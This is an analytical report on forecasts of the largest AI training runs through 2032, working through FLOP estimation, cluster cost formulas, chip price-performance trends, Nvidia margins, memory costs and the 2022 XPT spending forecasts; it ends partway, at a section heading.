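# Forecasts of the Largest AI Training Runs by 2032 and What They Imply for GPU Demand

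## From the size of a training run to the cost of its chips

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. A training run is the computation that fits one model's parameters to data. The developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Developers have made their runs larger nearly every year since about 2010, because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Forecasters now try to estimate how large the biggest run will be in the early 2030s.

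A forecast of the size of the largest training run in 2032 implies, given some assumption about future chips, how much hardware someone must buy for it and at what cost. AI models are trained on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed for video games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A big run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them working together for months. The calculation is short, but several of its inputs are easy to get wrong by a factor of two, and the errors multiply.

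### Counting the work in a run

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022 and still the usual reference chip, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations a second) in the number format most common in training.

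Developers sometimes publish the FLOP count of a training run. When they do not, outsiders estimate it, and the most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes two main methods. One calculates the count from the model's size and the amount of training data. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens of training data. Epoch AI gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens under this rule. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

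The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves on average. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

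Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% for runs on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. It assumes at most 20% for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. That stage consists largely of generating text, which makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units. As developers devote a larger share of their runs to reinforcement learning, average utilisation may well fall.

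Number precision complicates the count further. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and 8-bit arithmetic is less precise than 16-bit but faster. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI counts one operation as one FLOP whatever the format. The same cluster, running for the same time at the same utilisation, could therefore perform a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit or 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit, and its chips would cost the same in both cases. A cost estimate is safer if it uses the chip's peak speed in the same format as the run's FLOP count.

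The choice of precision also affects the H100-equivalent, a unit for comparing clusters built from different chips. It expresses a cluster's computing capacity as the number of H100s that would match it, and Epoch AI calculates it from 8-bit speeds. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100, peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit, so it counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

### The cost relation

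The hardware method of counting turns into a cost formula in three steps. It begins as

run size = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration,

with run size in FLOP, peak speed in FLOP/s per chip and duration in seconds. Solving for the number of chips gives

chips = run size ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × duration).

Cluster cost is the purchase price of the chips on which a run is trained, so it equals this number of chips times the price of one. That brings in a second property of the chip, its price, alongside its speed. Only their ratio matters, however. Price-performance is the peak computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of chip price buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Substituting it for the chip's speed and price leaves

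cluster cost = run size ÷ (utilisation × duration × price-performance).

The units are consistent, since dividing FLOP by seconds and by FLOP/s per dollar leaves dollars. The formula is useful for forecasting because it does not include the number of chips. A forecaster who can project price-performance does not need to know the still unknown design of 2032 accelerators or the number a developer will connect.

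Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in mid-2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run used H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit, with 40% utilisation, for 120 days (10.4 million seconds), each chip contributed 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million, or about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run would then have needed about 120,000 chips, which would cost about $3.1 billion at $26,000 each. Price-performance gives the same result more directly. At $26,000 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 provides 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, and 5 × 10²⁶ divided by (0.4 × 10.4 million × 3.8 × 10¹⁰) is about $3.1 billion.

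The figure of 120,000 chips is illustrative, because xAI has not published enough detail about the chips and days used to train Grok 4 to determine it. Fewer chips running for longer could supply the same compute. A 200-day run would need 72,000 chips costing $1.9 billion, and a 60-day run would need 240,000 chips costing $6.3 billion. Utilisation also affects the cost, though less. Over Epoch AI's typical range, the cluster for a 120-day run costs $4.2 billion at 30% utilisation and $2.5 billion at 50%.

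Chips are only part of the cost of a cluster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which models the cost of past runs in detail, adds 23% to the hardware cost for the network that connects the cluster. That would take a $26,000 chip to about $32,000. Buildings, power supply and cooling bring the total to roughly $45,000 per H100, or $5.4 billion for the example cluster. Epoch AI's estimate for a real site, the Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, is slightly higher. It puts the capital cost at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. A figure for the whole data centre is therefore about 1.7 to 1.9 times a figure for the chips alone, even when forecasters agree about the future.

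### What a run costs and what its cluster costs

Published figures for the cost of training a model are usually far below $3.1 billion. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. The figures are lower because the developer still owns the chips when the run ends and can use them to train other models or serve customers. Amortised cost is the share of the cluster's cost charged to one run, in proportion to the time the run occupies the chips.

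Epoch AI calculated its $490 million estimate in two ways. First, it estimated that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours and multiplied them by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Second, it estimated how fast the purchased chips lose value as better ones arrive, then added the run's share of that loss to the cost of electricity. Both calculations gave the same median. Electricity was a small part of the cost, at $25 million to $62 million for 310 gigawatt-hours priced at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

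Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours is lower than the roughly 347 million in the worked example, in which 120,000 chips run for 120 days. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's hours gives an achieved speed of about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, above the usual range, or 29% of its 8-bit peak, at the bottom of the range. Epoch AI warns that both its FLOP and hours figures rely on vague public statements by xAI, so there is little point in trying to settle the difference exactly. With Epoch AI's hours and the same 120 days, the cluster would have about 85,000 chips and cost about $2.2 billion.

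Cluster cost is the relevant measure for GPU demand because a training run needs all its chips at once, so either the developer or a cloud company that leases them out must have bought them. Amortised cost is the better measure of what the model cost its developer. For the same amount of compute, doubling the length of a run halves the size of the cluster but leaves the amortised cost unchanged, because the run uses the smaller cluster for twice as long.

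### Growth rates and the 5× trend

Most forecasts of run size take the form of a growth rate, which people write in at least three ways. An annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year. A factor of 1.5× is growth of 50%, and 5× is growth of 400% (a common slip is to call it 500%). A doubling time gives the months or years in which the quantity doubles. The third form counts orders of magnitude, or OOM, where one OOM is a factor of ten. To convert a growth factor g:

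OOM per year = log₁₀(g)

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ log₁₀(g)

The 0.301 is log₁₀(2), and 3.61 is 12 months × 0.301. For growth of 5× a year, log₁₀(5) is 0.70, so the doubling time is 3.61 ÷ 0.70, or 5.2 months. The annual growth factor g is 10 raised to the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

| Annual growth factor | Percentage growth | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
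| 10× | 900% | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 5× | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 3.5× | 250% | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| 2× | 100% | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 1.49× | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

OOMs are convenient for quantities that compound, because yearly growth can be added instead of multiplied. Growth of 5× per year is about 0.7 OOM per year, so three years of it is 2.1 OOM, or a factor of 125.

Training compute for frontier language models (the most compute-intensive ones of their time) has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated in November 2026). The compute of the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold over that period. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the growth rate. (Forecasters more often quote 80% intervals, ranges that they expect to contain the outcome with 80% probability.) Epoch AI's earlier estimates were slightly lower,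 at about 4× a year for notable models between 2010 and 2022 and a recommended 4–5× in its 2024 update.

Training runs have grown because they use more chips, last longer and use faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor, using models since 2018 that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of a run 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×, so the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Together, the three factors imply growth of about 3.6× a year. This is less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly in the same study, mainly because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable estimates and Epoch AI left it out of the main result.

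Each term in the cost relation can now be replaced by its growth factor. If duration and utilisation stay fixed,

growth of spending = growth of run size ÷ growth of price-performance.

Epoch AI's dashboard shows price-performance rising 1.49× a year since 2023. If run size grows 5× a year, the cost of the largest cluster would rise about 3.4× a year (5 ÷ 1.49), or 0.53 OOMs (0.70 − 0.17). At that pace, the $3.1 billion cost in the example would grow to about $120 billion in three years.

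But runs have also lengthened by 1.53× a year, and dividing by that too leaves past growth in cluster cost at only about 2.2× a year. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different periods and samples, but it suggests that longer runs have substantially reduced the hardware developers needed. Runs cannot keep lengthening forever, because progress in chips and software eventually makes a very long run out of date before it finishes. Once they stop lengthening, developers can sustain a 5× trend only by buying more and better chips.

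Longer runs do not reduce amortised cost, so it should have grown at the full 3.4× a year. The dashboard's figure for growth in training costs is 3.5×. Over the longer period since 2016, Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost grew more slowly, at 2.4× a year (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×). Their estimate based on rental prices was nearly the same, at 2.5×.

### The largest run as of late 2026

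Nobody outside a few companies knows how large the largest run is. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known run in the summary of findings on Epoch AI's website in September 2026. That is barely more than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for its predecessor, Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The ranking depends heavily on what companies disclose, and xAI said more about its hardware than its competitors did.

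For models whose developers disclose neither data nor hardware, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute to fit the relationship. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch AI gave no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reasoning models also use extra computation when they answer questions, so their scores are not a reliable guide to training compute. Across its database, Epoch AI gives estimates labeled "confident" a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and those labeled "speculative" a factor of 31.

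The strongest public candidate for a larger run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI described it as the product of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. OpenAI gave no FLOP count. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) put the duration at 90 to 120 days and the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, but gave no source for the duration.

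Those figures allow a rough estimate by the hardware method. A Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit, so a hundred thousand of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 10²⁷ in 120. With utilisation anywhere from 30% to 50%, the range widens to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit, the count doubles. A reasonable central guess for the 16-bit count is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Grok 4. Outside guesses for Anthropic's largest 2026 models are similar, around 1.3 × 10²⁷ counted in 8-bit. Anthropic has published no count, so these guesses are also based on the power and chips the company probably had.

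Both guesses for Astra are below the trend. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after fourteen months, in September 2026. That is three times the 16-bit guess and 1.5 times the 8-bit one. Some developer may have finished a larger run without disclosing it, or growth at the very top may have slowed since early 2025, when Grok 3 jumped well ahead of other models. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. Huang has said that OpenAI's next model will train on 400,000 GPUs, but he gave no date. If they are Blackwells and the run is as long as Astra's was by Infobae's figures, it would use roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit.

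## How much more computation a dollar buys each year

The 400,000 GPUs that Huang described for OpenAI's next model would cost around $16 billion if they are Blackwells at about $40,000 each. The cost of an equally fast cluster in 2032 depends on how quickly price-performance improves, and published rates of hardware progress range from about 30% to more than 60% a year.

Part of that spread comes from measuring different things. Speed per chip rises fastest, because Nvidia and its competitors keep building larger chips and charging more for them. Price-performance, or speed per dollar of purchase price, rises more slowly. Rental prices rise and fall with shortages and gluts of chips, and during 2026 they rose even for chips several years old.

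### Epoch AI's 49%

In the most recent estimate, from August 2026, Somala of Epoch AI calculated that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips had grown about 49% a year since 2023. Using sales estimates for 24 chips, Somala multiplied each chip's performance by the number sold each quarter, added up the results and divided by that quarter's total spending in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in larger numbers therefore count for more.

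Performance here means peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 has the same performance in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Somala fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values, and its slope gives the 49% annual growth rate. Refitting the line to random resamples of the data gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

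Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024. The 36–66% interval reflects how well a line fits these 12 quarters, which contain a single change of chip generation, so it is probably too narrow as a range for the next seven years.

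The fitted line also gives a higher rate than a comparison of the first and last quarters, which shows a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The rates differ because the figures for early 2023 are well above the line.

Export rules account for some of the rise. In early 2025, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a slowed-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market with a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Excluding the H20 raises that quarter's average by about 9%. Sales of the chip nearly stopped later that year, which by itself raised the average.

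### Older estimates and the choice of number format

Estimates from before 2026 mostly fell between 30% and 37% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the low end. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate by Hobbhahn and colleagues of a doubling roughly every two years (about 41% a year), with lower-precision formats adding up to another factor of ten. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. That figure doesn't contradict the 49% because it compares successive generations of chips over a much longer period.

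Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the number format. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per GPU in 16-bit grew 62% a year and launch prices grew 15%, so speed per dollar grew 41%. In 32-bit, speed per GPU grew 51% a year and speed per dollar grew 31%. The same chips at the same prices therefore give a growth rate close to the older 30% in 32-bit and well above it in 16-bit. Our World in Data's widely used chart, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, is in 32-bit.

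The 16-bit figure better reflects how developers train models now, but it includes two improvements that Nvidia can make only once. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. For GPUs from before 2016, Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed in both series.

Their prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the right comparison is with Epoch AI's unadjusted 45%. Growth of 41% a year over 18 years is close to 45% a year over three. Buyers who always want the fastest GPU of the year, as the developers of the largest runs usually do, gain slightly less. Speed per chip in that group grew 69% a year but launch prices grew 23%, so speed per dollar grew about 38% a year.

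Number format also affects Epoch AI's figure. The GB300, the upgraded Blackwell, took more than half of all spending at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's numbers imply that it performs about 1.5 times as many bit-operations as the earlier GB200. That gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic. GPUs usually run twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, the chip inside the GB300, runs about 3.1 times as fast. In 8-bit and 16-bit, where most training still happens, the B300 is no faster than its predecessor and costs more. Scoring the GB300 at its 8-bit speed and refitting the trend over the 12 quarters lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40%.

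Lower-precision number formats have the opposite effect. A FLOP count ignores the number format, so a developer who moves a run from 16-bit to 8-bit gets twice the FLOP from the same chips. Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure doesn't count this gain. One such halving spread over seven years would add about 10% a year, which compounds with the 49% to give 64%. Further halvings are unlikely to add much. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

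### Margins and in-house chips

A chip's price includes its designer's profit, and Nvidia's profit is large. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the basic Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to make, while buyers pay $33,000 to $42,000 for the version in Nvidia's racks. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

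Google and Amazon avoid most of that markup by designing their own chips. Google pays a median of about $4,100 for a TPU v6e that costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and the difference goes to Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges production. Amazon pays roughly $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that, at late-2025 prices, the GB300 delivers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, Trainium2 4.4 times and the TPU v6e 5.9 times.

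That comparison makes the in-house chips look better than it should. The GB300 figure is what an outside customer pays, while the other two are what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, before adding any margin of their own. A developer such as Anthropic that buys or rents TPUs also pays Google's markup. *AI chip sales* reports that Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices for such sales. The cost advantage matters most in forecasts about Google, which could train the largest run of 2032 on chips bought near cost.

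If Nvidia's margin fell, a dollar would buy more computation even without technical progress. At a 75% margin, a chip sells for four times its production cost. At 60%, roughly Broadcom's margin on TPUs, it would sell for 2.5 times its production cost. A drop from 75% to 60% would therefore let each dollar buy 1.6 times as much computation, or about 7% more a year over seven years. Competition may eventually lower the margin, but in late 2026 it was still near 75%, even though Nvidia's memory costs had soared.

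### Rubin and the memory shortage

Nvidia began volume shipments of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per Rubin GPU, against about $43,000 for a Blackwell GB300. Nvidia's figures for a 40,000-GPU Rubin installation work out to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit, compared with about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁵ for Blackwell. Rubin is therefore about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit.

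Large buyers mostly order whole racks of 72 GPUs, and these racks have become much more expensive. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, about twice the $4 million for a GB300 rack. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates $9.1 million. The two estimates differ mainly on memory and storage, which Morgan Stanley prices at about $2 million per rack and Bernstein at $3.2 million.

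Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the fast memory mounted next to the processor, to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, according to 卜淑情 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, so its memory would cost about $15,000 instead of $4,800. Bernstein adds the $15,000 to the $55,000, for a total of about $70,000 per GPU. The table shows how much Rubin improves on the GB300 at each of these prices.

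| Price used | Price increase over GB300 | 16-bit speed per dollar | 8-bit speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU at $55,000 | 1.3× | 1.25× | 2.7× |
| GPU with memory at 2027 prices, $70,000 | 1.6× | 1.0× | 2.2× |
| Whole rack, $7.8–9.1 million | 2.0–2.3× | 0.7–0.8× | 1.5–1.8× |

Rubin arrived a little over a year after the GB300, so growth of 49% a year would have brought a gain of about 1.65×. Buyers who train in 8-bit and pay for full racks are roughly on that trend, but those who train in 16-bit get less speed per rack dollar than before. No single growth rate for price-performance describes both cases, so a forecaster should use one measured in the same format as the FLOP count.

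Memory was already the largest component cost before the 2026 price increases. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the further increases on to customers instead of accepting a lower margin, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026). Nvidia is also cutting the memory capacity of its Rubin racks, which lowers the related costs by nearly half, according to a GF Securities analysis described in TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026).

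The shortage's effect on 2032 depends on when it ends. Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, warned that it could last a few years. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. If memory makers catch up by about 2029, prices should fall back, and the shortage would barely affect growth in computation per dollar measured from 2025 to 2032. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 needs a lower growth rate.

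*NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports an analyst estimate that a rack of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next step after Rubin, will cost 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as a Rubin rack. If Rubin Ultra comes a year after Rubin, its rack will have to be about 3.4 to 4 times as fast as a Rubin rack for computation per dollar to keep growing by 49% a year.

### What peak speed leaves out

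All these rates use peak speed, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth (how fast a GPU can read and write its memory) grew 23% a year per GPU but only 8% a year per dollar. If that continues, chips will spend more of their time idle, waiting for data, and utilisation in the cost relation will fall unless engineers find ways to work around the memory limit.

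Nvidia advertises that Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in Nvidia's 4-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. In *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer reviewing the specifications guesses that most workloads will run only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on a GB300 without special tuning. At 2.0 to 2.3 times the rack price, a gain of that size would not improve performance per dollar.

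For some work, peak speed understates progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year on an Epoch index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6×. The index covers running finished models, so it is weak evidence about large training runs, and it measures total capacity, which also grows when companies buy more chips.

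### Rental prices in 2026

Renting a GPU became more expensive during 2026, even though the hardware should have been losing value. Silicon Data figures reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* show the hourly rent for an H100 rising from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August, and for a B200 from a little under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Ornn Data's figures, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show a smaller rise of 35% for the H100 by October, but rises of 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The two sources disagree most about the B200, and the two extra months in Ornn's figures can explain only part of that gap.

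At $3 an hour, the 246 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 would cost about $740 million, roughly 50% more than Epoch's $490 million estimate for the same chips. An amortised cost based on rental prices can therefore rise even while price-performance improves.

New chips also have a smaller price advantage when rented than when bought. From October 2026 the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The B300 is about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation costs about 15% less than on the H100.

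### Transistor limits

Chips have become faster largely because manufacturers have made transistors smaller, which they cannot do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to their transistor size and number of processing cores, then extends the trend in each until it reaches a limit. The limit for transistor size is between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, the smaller figure being roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that point, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, but this also has a limit.

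The median date for reaching the first limit is 2030, and for the second it is 2033. In most simulations, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision.

Rubin is already in that range. Its ordinary 32-bit speed is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. But the model leaves out tensor cores, which are about 15 times as fast on the same chip and perform nearly all the computation in AI training. It also doesn't account for stacking circuits in layers. The predicted ceiling is therefore too low for AI chips, although tensor cores will run into the same limit on transistor size.

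Other estimates in the study allow for more improvement. Veedrac (2021) puts the remaining gain in transistor density at 20- to 100-fold. Cotra (2020) expected the cost of computation to level off only after falling by about six orders of magnitude from 2020. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, that would take some 35 years, so Cotra's limit would not slow progress by 2032. The argument that progress will slow seems sound to me, but the case for dating the slowdown to the first half of the 2030s seems weak.

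### Seven years of compounding

Small differences in the annual rate compound into large differences in what a dollar buys over the seven years from the end of 2025 to the end of 2032. The last column shows what it would cost in 2032 to match the total peak speed of the chips that $10 billion bought in 2025.

| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Gain after seven years | 2032 cost of $10 billion of 2025 capacity |
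|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30× | 2.6 years | 6.3× | $1.6 billion |
| 1.41× | 2.0 years | 11× | $900 million |
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 16× | $610 million |
| 1.66× | 1.4 years | 35× | $290 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 5.5, slightly more than one year of growth in training compute at the 5× trend. For the same training run, a forecaster who assumes 1.30× will therefore estimate a cluster cost 5.5 times as high as one who assumes 1.66×.

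The evidence favours the lower half of Epoch AI's interval. The 49% annual growth rate falls to about 40% when the GB300's performance is measured in 8-bit, growth over the 18-year record is near 41% a year, and Rubin's rack prices rose almost as fast as its speed. A shift to 8-bit training or a lower Nvidia margin could push the rate back up, but each could happen only once. A slowdown near 2030 would have a modest effect by 2032. If price-performance grew 49% a year through 2030 and 20% a year for the next two years, the seven-year gain would be 10.6×, the same as steady growth of 40% a year.

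## What superforecasters, experts and Metaculus predicted

Price-performance determines how large a training run a given budget buys, and several groups of forecasters have tried to predict the budget. The oldest forecasts date from 2022, so they can now be checked against four years of events.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The other 89 were experts in one of those subjects or in existential risk generally. The institute divided participants into teams that exchanged arguments in writing. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

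Question 46 was about how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For each date, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. (A 5th percentile of $10 million means a 5% chance that spending will be below $10 million.) Because the question was about a single experiment, the forecasts are closer to amortised cost than to the price of the cluster. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and fewer than 20 experts answered, and at most seven of the experts specialised in AI.

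The median superforecaster expected the largest experiment of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Ajeya Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) that both groups' medians for 2030 were around $100 million to $180 million. A discussion under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives a median of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million.

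Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives only a doubling time for 2050. The superforecasters' median forecast doubles every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies a 2050 median of about $300 million.

| End of year | Superforecasters' median | Median of their 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | $70 million |
| 2030 | $100 million | $250 million |
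| 2050 | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

If Epoch AI's $490 million estimate is right, the cost of Grok 4 exceeded the median forecast for 2050 in 2025. Infobae's figure of $500 million to $1 billion for GPT-6 Astra reaches the 95th percentile of the forecasts for 2050.

### Carrying the forecasts to 2032

Hadshar also converted the forecasts into annual growth rates to compare them with the inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model of when AI might transform the economy. The superforecasters' answers implied spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's default inputs, which extrapolated past growth, were 34% to 91% a year. The table extends each range to 2032.

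| Forecast | Starting point | Annual growth | Largest run in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6.4–11% | $57–81 million |
| Experts | $60 million in 2024 | 5.7–19.5% | $93–250 million |
| Epoch AI's 2023 defaults | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91% | $840 million–$21 billion |

At these growth rates, the superforecasters' forecast for 2032 is below $100 million. But that assumes a single rate for 26 years, while their medians rise 19% a year until 2030 and less than 6% a year after that. Following the medians gives about $110 million in 2032.

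These spending forecasts can be converted to FLOP using another XPT question, on the price of computing hardware. From the superforecasters' median answer, Hadshar derived 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price of computation halving every 4.1 years. At that price, their $35 million would have bought 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, less than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to train Llama 3.1 405B that year. The $110 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2032, less than Grok 4 used in 2025. Run size would grow 37% a year, while Epoch AI measures 400% a year for frontier language models.

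The forecast of a $110 million training run implies almost no demand for chips by current standards. Grok 4's cluster cost roughly 4.5 to 6 times the amortised cost of training the model, so a $110 million run would need a cluster costing about $500 million to $700 million, which is less than Nvidia's average daily revenue in the autumn of 2026.

### Why they expected so little

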